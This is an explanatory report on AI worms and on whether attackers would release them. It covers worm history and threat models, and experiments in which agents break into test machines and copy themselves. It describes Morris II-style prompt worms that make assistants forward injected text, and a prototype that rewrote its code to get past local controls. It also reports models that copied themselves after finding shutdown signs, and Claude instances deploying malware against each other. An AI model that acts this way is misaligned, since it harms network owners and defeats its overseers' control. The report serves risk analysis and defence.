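# Would attackers release self-propagating AI agents?

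## What is a self-propagating AI agent?

A self-propagating AI agent, or AI worm, is malicious software that uses a language model to choose its attacks and copies itself from one computer to the next without an operator. It combines the computer worm, which is decades old, with the AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a command line so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A team based at the University of Toronto built a working prototype in 2026. It copied itself to about 62 percent of the 33 machines in a sealed test network within a week (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

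People disagree about whether anyone would release a self-propagating AI agent, because attackers have mostly given up large worms of any kind. The record used in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, has only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Perhaps attackers lost the means, as email filters and automatic updates closed the routes that amateurs had used. Or perhaps they lost interest, since a worm attracts the police and a quiet intrusion into one rich company pays better. An AI model that makes worms easier to build should bring them back if the first explanation is right, but would change little if the second is. Halstead and Righetti favour the first explanation for amateurs and put more weight on the second for criminal groups and states.

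Experts also disagree about how much the prototype proves. Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, told Live Science that if one hole is closed, the program will just look for another (*'You can't patch your way out of it'*, 2026). Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the work "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The test network had no active defences, and the researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems.

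### Worms, exploits and botnets

Malware is software written to do harm or to take control of a machine without permission. A virus is malware that attaches itself to a program or document and spreads when a person opens the infected file. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. The distinction is blurry in practice, because many early worms arrived as email attachments and mailed themselves to everyone in the recipient's address book only after the recipient opened them.

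To get into a machine without the victim's help, malware needs a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware, and an exploit, meaning code or a technique that uses the flaw to gain access. Vendors repair flaws by issuing patches. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. Attackers can still use older flaws because many owners install patches late. WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw for which a patch had been out for months. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that lets an attacker run code on a distant machine, needs no action by the victim, gives administrator rights or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. They regard getting such an exploit as the main technical obstacle to a worm that destroys data on a large scale.

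Malware's payload is what it does once inside a computer. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key, while spyware sends information back to the attacker. Some worms have no payload, like SQL Slammer in 2003, which did its damage through the volume of network traffic it generated. Others assemble a botnet, a network of infected machines that one party can command, typically to send spam or flood a website with requests. Traditionally, the attacker directs these machines from a command server, so anyone who seizes that server cuts the botnet off from its owner.

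A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, so they can refuse a request, log it, or close the account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. An attacker who controls the computer it runs on can also bypass its safety training.

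### Which steps the model decides

Every worm repeats the same cycle. It searches for machines it can reach and works out what software they run, uses a flaw to take control of one, and starts a copy of itself there. The copy then begins its own search. Guan and colleagues call these steps discovery, exploitation and replication.

The author of a conventional worm decides all of this before release. Some worms carry several exploits, and security testers have toolkits that can try many exploits against a target. But a worm's exploits are fixed at release, and if none of them work on a machine, the worm moves on.

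In the Toronto prototype, the model reads the results of a scan, guesses what the weakness is, writes the commands or attack code, reads the error message when an attempt fails, and tries something else. Ordinary code fixes the order of the eight phases, checks that the program has access to a machine before it tries to gain administrator rights there, limits the number of attempts, and gives the model notes on published flaws that seem to fit the target. Copying depends most heavily on prepared tools. On its own, the model kept making syntax errors when it tried to set up its software on a new machine, so the team wrote tools that package and launch the copy, and the model steps in when an installation goes wrong.

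The defining change is that an AI agent chooses how to break into each machine as it runs. A defender can no longer stop the worm by closing a single hole, because the next machine may have a reused password or a badly configured web server. The prototype read published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. It did not find zero-days, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could enter a machine with no known weakness. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that malware has always been able to threaten any connected device that runs vulnerable software.

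An AI worm also differs from an ordinary worm that someone wrote with AI's help. Halstead and Righetti estimate the danger from the second kind, where a person uses a model to find a flaw and write an elite exploit, then releases a program that does not rewrite itself. They exclude worms that "agentically change their code after release", but say such worms might cause comparable harm without elite exploits and might become feasible sooner. Their evidence on who would want to release destructive self-spreading code therefore applies fairly well to AI worms, but their evidence on who could build it applies much less.

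### Three different things called AI worms

Researchers and journalists use "AI worm" to mean a prompt worm, an agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere, or an agent that brings its own model. The differences matter most to the people who have to stop these worms.

A prompt worm is text that makes an AI assistant pass the same text on to other assistants. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a well-known example, Morris II, which spreads between email assistants. The assistant stores an incoming message, later retrieves it as background for a reply, and follows its instruction to copy the text into that reply. *AgentWorm* (2026) extends the idea to OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents on one's own computer, which keeps each agent's personality and working rules in plain text files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a version that saves itself in files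 the agents load at start-up, so it survives a restart and can cross from one agent program to another. A prompt worm spreads only where AI applications read one another's text, so the people who run those applications can stop it by filtering messages, deleting the text from saved files and requiring a person's approval before an assistant forwards anything. Model developers can help by training models to put their user's instructions above those in an email, although attackers still get past that training.

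An agent that breaks into machines can run its model on another computer. Each infected machine then holds only a small program, which sends what it observes to the model, on a vendor's servers or a server the attacker rents, and carries out the model's instructions. Such a worm has the same weakness as a botnet with one command server. If the vendor closes the account or the hosting company disconnects the server, every copy loses access to the model at once. However, Guan and colleagues point out that a future worm could harvest access keys for commercial models from the machines it infects, in which case the vendor would have to find and cancel the keys of many innocent customers.

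The Toronto prototype belongs to the remaining type, the agent that runs its own model on the victims' hardware. The Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The worm can carry the model's weights with it, or download them from a public site onto each new machine. Guan and colleagues chose a model that fits on one data-centre graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Infected machines without such a chip, such as cameras, use the model on infected machines that have one. There is no vendor that could refuse service, so defenders have to clean or disconnect the machines, close the weaknesses, and divide their networks so that one computer cannot reach all the others. A surviving copy can reinfect a machine they have already cleaned. A public site can still withdraw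 the weights that a worm depends on downloading, and a worm is also limited if few of the infected machines have graphics processors, because only those can do the planning. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to be able to spread this way on household devices such as Android TV boxes within months, and think the result would be hard to shut down. They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of infected machines taking days to double.

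A single attack can mix these types. Euronews (2026) reported that in tests by Palisade Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed working copies of the open-weight model Qwen in 81 percent of attempts. Anthropic could have cut off Claude, which did the breaking in, but had no control over the Qwen copies left behind.

### On purpose, by accident, or unasked

Someone may deliberately release an AI worm for money, for a political aim, or to see what happens. The worm can still have effects its maker didn't intend. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also hit companies in Russia. Damage to the maker, the maker's country or its allies is called blowback.

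A worm can also escape by accident. Marcus Hutchins, who found the switch that halted WannaCry, suspects from flaws in its code that it got out before its makers had finished it. AI testing could lead to similar accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during an evaluation. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were not worms, but a worm tested in the same environment could have escaped. The Toronto team's prototype rewrote its own code several times to get past local controls, so the team put every barrier outside the virtual machines in which it ran.

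An agent might also copy itself without being told to. Palisade's researchers, by contrast, instructed their models to replicate and pointed them at vulnerable machines. One outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". Anthropic came closer to the unprompted case when it gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting goals in a shared programming job. The instances deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Such behaviour raises questions about how developers train and supervise their models, while the question of what attackers would do concerns deliberate release and accidents by people who build worms.

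### Capability, willingness and the five attacker classes

Halstead and Righetti split the chance of an attack into two parts. Capability is the probability that an attacker of a given class could launch a data-destroying worm within a year if they wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch one if they could. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance of an attack from that class.

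The words "at least one" make the size of a class of attackers important. Suppose that one hobbyist in 100,000 would release a destructive worm, and that a million hobbyists decide independently. The chance that none of them is willing is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, which is less than one in 20,000, so at least one is almost certain to be willing. In a class of five states, the same rate would make even one willing member very unlikely. For a large class, the open question is therefore whether any willing member is capable, while for a small class of states, the motives of particular governments matter much more.

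The classes, labelled TA1 to TA5 for "threat actor", rank attackers by the largest operation they could mount. Halstead and Righetti take the scale from RAND, a research organisation.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyist | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2, lone professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
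| TA3, experienced team | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
| TA4, state-level team of 100 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| TA5, state-level team of 1,000 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

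The numbers in the last column are rough estimates from a small survey. Each state counts as one attacker, however many hacking units it runs, and all members of a class are assumed to be equally capable. An attacker's class also reveals little about how hard a particular attack was. States launched WannaCry and NotPetya, but neither operation needed the full resources of a TA4 or TA5 team. The scale has no class for a university laboratory that loses control of a prototype.

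An AI worm's capability may depend less on its model than on the program around it. Guan and colleagues credit their result to the harness, the code that organises the model's memory, tools and sequence of steps. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that anyone can download for free, but they have withheld its name and the harness. A hobbyist today would still have to build a harness, which would be much easier if one were published or stolen.

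## Who released the large computer worms, and why did such worms become rare?

Investigators traced several of the best-known early worms to one person each, and none of them seems to have planned to make a living from it. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely over the internet. According to the appeals court that reviewed his case, he wanted to show how poor network security was. His program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another even if the answer was yes, in case an administrator had faked the answer to keep it out. Morris had underestimated how often copies would reach machines that were already infected, so machines filled with copies and stopped working. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was too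 clogged to deliver it in time. A federal court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

David L. Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, released Melissa in March 1999. It travelled in a Word document and mailed itself to the first 50 people in the address book of anyone who opened it. Melissa had no destructive payload, and the damage came from the flood of email. Smith claimed the damage was an accident, which Halstead and Righetti could neither confirm nor rule out. He admitted in a plea agreement causing more than $80 million in damage, and a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

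ILOVEYOU, from May 2000, was far more harmful. It reached about 50 million systems, ruined documents and sent passwords back to its author, Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. Prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Halstead and Righetti think he may have wanted to prove his skill, but de Guzman told a journalist twenty years later that he wanted passwords for internet accounts because he could not afford his own.

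The Sasser worm of 2004 spread without any action by users. It entered through a network port that Windows left open, and it infected between 500,000 and a million systems. A correctly configured firewall or a patch that Microsoft had already issued would have stopped it. Acquaintances reported its author, a German teenager named Sven Jaschan, to Microsoft in the hope of a $250,000 reward. The authorities suspected that he, too, wanted to show what he could do. A court gave him a 21-month suspended sentence. Of these four authors, only Smith went to prison.

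### From pranks to business

Around 2003, some worms began to have an obvious commercial use. SoBig made infected machines send spam. Mimail attacked the websites of anti-spam organisations, and some versions stole credit card details, so spammers may have written it or paid for it. In January 2004, MyDoom assembled a botnet to flood the websites of Microsoft and SCO, a software company then in court over the ownership of Linux code. Nobody has identified its author. Some blamed angry supporters of open-source software, and others suspected a financial motive.

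Politics also motivated some attackers. A group calling itself the Indian Snakes wrote Yaha to attack Pakistani websites after Pakistani hackers defaced Indian ones.

By 2007 organised criminals were running the largest botnets that worms had built. Halstead and Righetti attribute the Storm worm to the Russian Business Network, a crime group that charged clients for attacks on anti-spam sites and security companies. Storm spread through emails that tricked people into running it. Estimates of the size of its botnet range from one million to 50 million machines. The US government also tied Storm to Peter Levashov, a Russian spammer who pleaded guilty in 2018 to running several botnets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served.

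### Why Conficker's owners barely used it

Conficker, the largest worm of the period after 2004, exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had rushed out a patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers carried one of its first two versions, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security.

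Every day, each infected machine generated the same new list of 250 internet domain names and tried them in turn, so Conficker's operators could send orders to all the machines by registering one of the names and putting instructions there. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that administer domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names first. Early in 2009 the operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

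In April 2009 they used that direct channel to install Waledac, a program that sends spam, and scareware, a fake antivirus product that frightens people into paying to remove threats that do not exist. The update that had delivered them removed itself on 3 May, and nothing bigger followed. The removal led researchers to suspect that the owners had rented out the botnet for a month.

Mark Bowden, a journalist who had written a book about the Conficker worm, explained in the New York Times in 2019 why its creators abandoned it. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises his account, which draws on a 2015 article in a US government journal with a small, vetted readership. Bowden wrote that most experts now believed Ukrainian criminals were building a platform for theft and that the worm spread much further than they wanted. Its growth alarmed security experts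 around the world, and Conficker became "too hot to use". An executive at the security firm Symantec had made the same argument to Dark Reading, calling the botnet "too toxic" for its operators to activate fully, because so many people were watching it that the operators might give themselves away.

The owners had trouble using their botnet from the start. The first version made every infected machine try to download a file from the website of a scareware business, which paid hackers for each sale they brought in. In 12 hours the site received more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 internet addresses, KrebsOnSecurity reported. The file was not there, and if it had been, that many simultaneous downloads would probably have crashed the site.

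Not everyone accepts that fear kept Conficker quiet. Rodney Joffe of the network company Neustar dismissed the idea in The Register (2010). Members of the Working Group believed they had kept the owners from gaining control, and the infection figures give this view some support. The version with the direct channel reached about a million machines and had shrunk to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December 2009. The millions of machines running earlier versions depended mainly on domain names that the group was blocking. The owners may therefore have been unable to use most of their botnet, whether or not they feared the police.

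There is also some evidence that Conficker made money. In June 2011 police in the United States and seven other countries seized equipment from a scareware gang that had taken $72 million from about 960,000 victims. Ukraine's security service said the gang had used Conficker. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the FBI would say only that there were "indications" that a variant of the worm was one of the ways the gang delivered its scareware. KrebsOnSecurity could not establish how large a part the worm had played. A Swede who had processed the gang's card payments was sentenced to 48 months in prison, more than twice Smith's sentence for Melissa, according to the Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*.

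On balance, "too hot to use" is a reasonable description of the botnet as a whole, but it is an outsider's interpretation, and the owners never explained themselves. In both accounts, the worm's size hurt its owners, either by frightening them or by bringing together the defenders who locked them out.

### The record of 17 worms

To track how the number of large worms changed over time, Halstead and Righetti rely on a list that Tom Johansmeyer published in War on the Rocks in 2024. Johansmeyer used to run a firm that estimates the insurance industry's losses from catastrophes. His list contains 21 cyberattacks since 1998 that each affected a "significant number" of companies and, by at least one public estimate, cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. He explains in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* that he chose $800 million because a $1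 billion minimum would have excluded two of the events.

Seventeen of the attacks were worms, and 13 of those appeared between 1999 and 2004. The table groups the worms by date, using Halstead and Righetti's classification.

| Years | Worms | Spread mainly by email | Clearly made for money | Used an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2007–2008 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
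| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Halstead and Righetti also sort the worms by motive. About a quarter were clearly financial, and another 12 percent may have been. A quarter may have been meant to cause broad destruction. 12 percent were clearly aimed at a particular target, such as a country or a company, and another 12 percent may have been. 12 percent seem to have been written to prove the author's skill. The motive is unknown for about 30 percent. The shares overlap because some worms, such as ILOVEYOU, fall under two headings, and the sample is so small that each worm adds about six percentage points.

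Halstead and Righetti assume that the worms with unknown motives were not released for money, because they see no obvious way those worms could have earned any. That seems hasty, since two of them, Klez and Swen, switched off antivirus software, which would have helped someone who planned to install something else later. The de Guzman case also shows the risk of guessing motives from what a worm did. Still, money cannot explain most of the worms released before 2003, and many people were evidently willing to release one without being paid.

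The damage figures are much less reliable than the counts. Johansmeyer took them from public sources, including news sites and company blogs that almost never explain their methods, and used the highest number where sources disagreed. He did this because he wanted to show that cyberattacks cost less than many people fear even on generous estimates, but it makes the individual figures unreliable. His list puts SoBig's damage at $65 billion, while estimates given at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, one of his sources gives more than $1 billion, over ten times what Smith admitted.

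Many of the largest early damage estimates come from mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and, according to its critics, gained publicity from high numbers. In its data, annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. In a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, losses grew only 1.6-fold over the same years. Halstead and Righetti calculate that at the survey's growth rate, the 2003 total would be $4 billion instead of $120 billion, and they would not be surprised if the early estimates were at least ten times too high.

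This also weakens the count of worms, more than Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. They argue that inflated figures do not distort the trend because they found no reason to think the inflation changed over time, but their own comparison of mi2g with the survey is a reason to think it did. If estimates were most inflated around 2003, some worms from those years may be on the list only because somebody exaggerated their cost. Melissa would not qualify for the list at the $80 million that Smith admitted.

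The list also has gaps, such as Blaster, which Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure ranked with Melissa, Sasser and Conficker as a historic outbreak (Hypponen (2009), *The Conficker Mystery*). *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer (2026)) has since raised the number of events to 24, still using public estimates. Johansmeyer's earlier update in The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, added four events that together cost $5.7 billion, compared with a previous average of $14.8 billion per event. He concluded that major attacks had become more frequent but less severe, but the fall in severity depends heavily on the doubtful early figures.

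Infection counts are a better guide, though also rough. Six of the 13 worms released before 2005 infected more than a million machines. In 2017, WannaCry infected about 230,000 and NotPetya about 670,000. Specialists had noticed the decline by 2009, when Hypponen opened a paper by saying that network worms "were supposed to be dead".

### A market for quiet access

One explanation for the decline is that attackers began using their skills to make money. *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) describes a change from a "reputation economy", in which hackers earned respect for defacing websites or writing viruses, to a cash economy of spam, fraud and extortion. The researchers recorded seven months of messages in 2006 from public chat channels where criminals traded with one another. The logs contained more than 13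 million messages from over 100,000 user names, including about 87,000 different card numbers that passed the standard checksum. Sellers advertised bank logins, lists of email addresses and hacked computers, and one offered control of a Linux machine for a single MasterCard number.

Traders specialised, so no one had to carry out a whole crime alone. Someone planning a fraud could buy stolen logins, pay a "cashier" to turn them into money, and use a third party's hacked computers. Cheating was common, so channel administrators vouched for reliable traders.

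To an attacker seeking profit, a hacked computer is worth roughly what it earns per day multiplied by the number of days the attacker keeps control. An outbreak that makes the news shortens that time because administrators install patches, security companies publish removal tools, and the police investigate. Conficker infected an enormous number of machines, but its owners could use them on very few days.

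Criminals could also buy infections without spreading anything themselves. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, studied services that installed a client's malware on computers for a fee. Prices ran from $7 to $180 per thousand infections (The Journalist's Resource, *Measuring pay-per-install*). At those rates, one installation on each of ten million computers, about as many as Conficker infected, would have cost between $70,000 and $1.8 million. The lower end is more realistic, because many of Conficker's machines were in India, elsewhere in Asia and in Brazil, while buyers paid most for American and British ones. The top sellers at the scareware business that the first Conficker version contacted were earning hundreds of thousands of dollars a month without any worm on that scale.

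By 2012 attackers could also rent the means of breaking in. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012) describes services that infected the browsers of people who visited a booby-trapped website, so the client needed no exploit of their own. A client who pays for 5,000 infections gets about that many, whereas the author of a worm cannot choose how many computers it infects.

These studies show that a cheaper and quieter alternative existed, but not that it caused the decline. Franklin and colleagues described the shift from reputation to money as widely observed but did not measure it. Their logs date from 2006, two years after the last large amateur worm, and the prices are from later still. Other researchers doubted that much money changed hands in channels that anyone, including the police, could join. A market for stolen goods also does not obviously explain why people who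 had never wanted money stopped writing worms. Some of them may have found paid work, legal or illegal. By 2007 even legitimate companies were buying newly discovered flaws, so a talented teenager could sell one instead of using it to show off.

### Closed doors

The other explanation is that amateurs could no longer release worms that spread widely. Nine of the 13 worms released before 2005 spread mainly by email, which soon became harder to spread through. Microsoft introduced its SmartScreen mail filter in 2003 and said a year later that the filter stopped more than 90 percent of unwanted mail. Google now says its filters catch more than 99.9 percent.

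Similar changes hindered worms that attacked Windows directly. In 2003, Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to the big outbreaks. Changes to Windows XP's update settings in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 to 90 percent, according to figures Halstead and Righetti cite. That August, Microsoft also began turning on the Windows firewall by default, which closed the kind of port that Sasser had used. Johansmeyer's list includes no amateur worm after Sasser.

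Calleja and colleagues studied malware source code and found that the average effort behind a piece of malware in their sample rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. They put ILOVEYOU at two person-weeks, Sasser at two person-months and MyDoom at eight. Halstead and Righetti, who also use this study, estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of work by hackers as skilled as a state's.

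The rising average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much work authors put in rather than the least that would have sufficed. Professionals who expect to earn money from a program for years will build more into it than a student who wants brief fame. Better defences would raise the average, but so would the shift towards professional authors that the incentive explanation implies. The dates of Microsoft's changes are more persuasive, because the changes came just before the amateurs disappeared. The defence explanation also fits the way the largest early worms spread. Five of the six that infected more than a million machines before 2005 were email worms, which would have had to pass a modern mail filter on almost every hop.

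If breaking into computers becomes easy again, the capability explanation implies that amateurs will be among the first to release worms, since so many tried when it was easy. The incentive explanation implies that a criminal who gets a powerful new exploit will use it quietly or sell it. Each explanation could be true of different people, in which case easier attacks would bring back the hobbyists without changing what most professionals do.

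Conficker is some evidence against the idea that profit alone had ended worms by 2008. Criminals already had a cash market to sell into, but they still built a worm as soon as a suitable flaw turned up. A group of botnet specialists who were meeting when Microsoft published the patch thought the flaw was the first in Windows in several years that a worm could really use. Chinese hackers were selling or sharing tools for it by September 2008, and a program called Gimmiv had used it to infect a small number of computers, mostly in Asia. At least two more pieces of malware tried it between the patch and Conficker's release. However, other gangs may have learned from what happened after Conficker's release not to repeat it.

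### The EternalBlue leak

A clearer test came on 14 April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. EternalBlue was an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and it gave an attacker full control of a machine without any action by the victim. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built it by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years before the group stole a collection of the agency's tools. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, on 14 March, after the NSA warned the company that others had the exploit. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before the patch.

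Johansmeyer's list had no worm for more than eight years before North Korea's WannaCry, which appeared 28 days after the EternalBlue exploit leaked. Russia's NotPetya appeared 74 days after the leak. Both worms contained EternalBlue, so the leak explains their timing.

WannaCry is the stronger case for the capability explanation. On 9 February, two months before the leak, researchers found an early version that could encrypt files but could not spread by itself. Its makers evidently already wanted to extort money with ransomware. The leak let them turn it into a worm, and they did so within a month.

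NotPetya is harder to interpret. The Russian hacking unit Sandworm began work on it in December 2016, and there are signs that the unit had the NSA's exploits by February 2017, before the public did. Russia can also develop its own exploits, but it may have lacked one it was willing to lose. A state that puts a secret exploit into a worm reveals it to every security company, and can no longer rely on it for espionage. An exploit that is already public and patched has no such value left. The leak may therefore have reduced what Russia stood to lose by releasing a worm, without giving it a capability it had lacked.

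Either way, the supply of exploits mattered, which we would not expect if worms had become rare only because attackers lost interest. But WannaCry and NotPetya are only two cases, and both came from governments. North Korea was under heavy sanctions and raised money through crime, and Russia was in an armed conflict with the country it attacked. Neither government's hackers had to fear arrest by their own police. A criminal gang does, and it also depends on customers, payment services and a host country that ignores it. The two governments' choices are therefore a poor guide to what such a gang would do with the same exploit.

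Anyone could download EternalBlue from 14 April 2017, including experienced criminal groups and the roughly one million hobbyists that Halstead and Righetti count. Criminals used it for quieter purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and Johansmeyer's list includes no criminal worm from 2017 or later. This is roughly what we would expect if professional criminals had found better ways to earn money.

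The absence of an amateur worm is harder for Halstead and Righetti to explain, because they think it almost certain that some hobbyist would release a destructive worm if any could. They can reply that hobbyists had little time, since a patch already existed and administrators hurried to install it after WannaCry struck. They can also reply that turning a leaked spying tool into a reliable worm takes skill, even with the hardest part done. Both replies are reasonable, but if the remaining work was enough to stop a million hobbyists, they lacked more than the exploit.

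## What have self-replicating AI agents done in experiments?

After the EternalBlue leak, hobbyists still had to turn the exploit into a program that spreads reliably on its own, and none did so on a large scale. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much of that work AI agents can do. By mid-2026, agents had broken into test machines, installed working language models on them and started copies of themselves that attacked more machines. The researchers had made all of these machines easy to enter.

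### Copying without breaking in

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute split replication into parts in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of storage, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

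Testing a model on separate tasks can't show whether it would complete all of them in a row. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each of eight steps 80 percent of the time will complete the whole sequence only about 17 percent of the time.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a longer sequence of steps in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 models, mostly open-weight, to the same program for running commands, and asked each model ten times to create a separate, working copy of itself on another machine. The model had to transfer its files, identify and install missing software, and start both the copied model and the program around it. A trial counted as a success only if both responded to requests.

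Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The smallest had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose from 10 percent for a model of that size to 70 percent for one with 123 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models and reported that they could complete only a few replication tasks. Pan and colleagues objected that the companies had not published enough detail about the programs around their models for others to repeat the tests.

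The agents in the Fudan study already had access to the target, a container on a physical server that the researchers controlled, so they did not have to break in. An ordinary script can also copy files to a machine it has access to and start a program there. But the study shows that fairly small models could work out the installation themselves and deal with missing software, which a fixed script does badly. Pan and colleagues also saw cases where a system copied itself without being asked, after finding signs that people meant to shut it down.

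### Palisade's test across model generations

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-copying together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave an agent the address of a web application with a single flaw and told it to break in, find the login details for the machine running the application, and install a language model there along with the program that turns the model into an agent. The run succeeded if the new model answered requests. The experiments used four applications at different stages, each with a different type of common flaw.

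The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen. The table gives results against the first application and excludes runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Gained administrator rights | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
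| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never left a working copy, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so in 33 percent of runs.

The rate rose from 6 to 81 percent because later models got better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar server, which is tedious system administration, rather than at hacking. Claude Opus 4 broke into the target in every run, but it moved the model's files across in only eight runs and got the model to answer in two. A worm whose copies use a model on another computer can skip most of the installation work, so the older models may already have been capable enough for that kind of worm against targets this easy.

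The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes them higher. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 runs and left a working copy in about 15 percent of all 82 runs. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124. Air and colleagues found that Qwen's refusals were inconsistent, and an attacker can remove an open-weight model's safety training anyway.

The team then tested whether the copies could replicate themselves again. With the largest Qwen model, 9 percent of runs succeeded at the second machine and 6 percent at the third. In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first. The model broke into the second server and installed itself there, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth, using a different flaw each time. The sequence took 2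 hours and 41 minutes, and the team stopped it at the fourth server. If each step had the 33 percent success rate that this model reached in the main test, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence that one would keep going.

The UK institute measured a similar improvement. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute recorded no spontaneous attempts by models to replicate.

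### Seven days in the Toronto network

Palisade told its agents which machine to attack, but the Toronto prototype had to find its own targets. Guan and colleagues tested it on FakeCorp, a network of 33 virtual machines running several versions of Linux and three generations of Windows Server, along with stand-ins for small connected devices. Some machines had published software flaws, including EternalBlue. Others had default passwords, exposed interfaces or badly written web applications, weaknesses the agent had to recognise without a published exploit.

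Each of the 15 runs began with one agent on one machine and lasted seven days, with no human help. On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. Copies launched further copies for an average of five generations, and seven at most. Guan and colleagues say the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but that is its share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified. It took over 70 percent of all 33 machines. Their figure of 61.8 percent for machines where the worm started a copy is a share of all 33.

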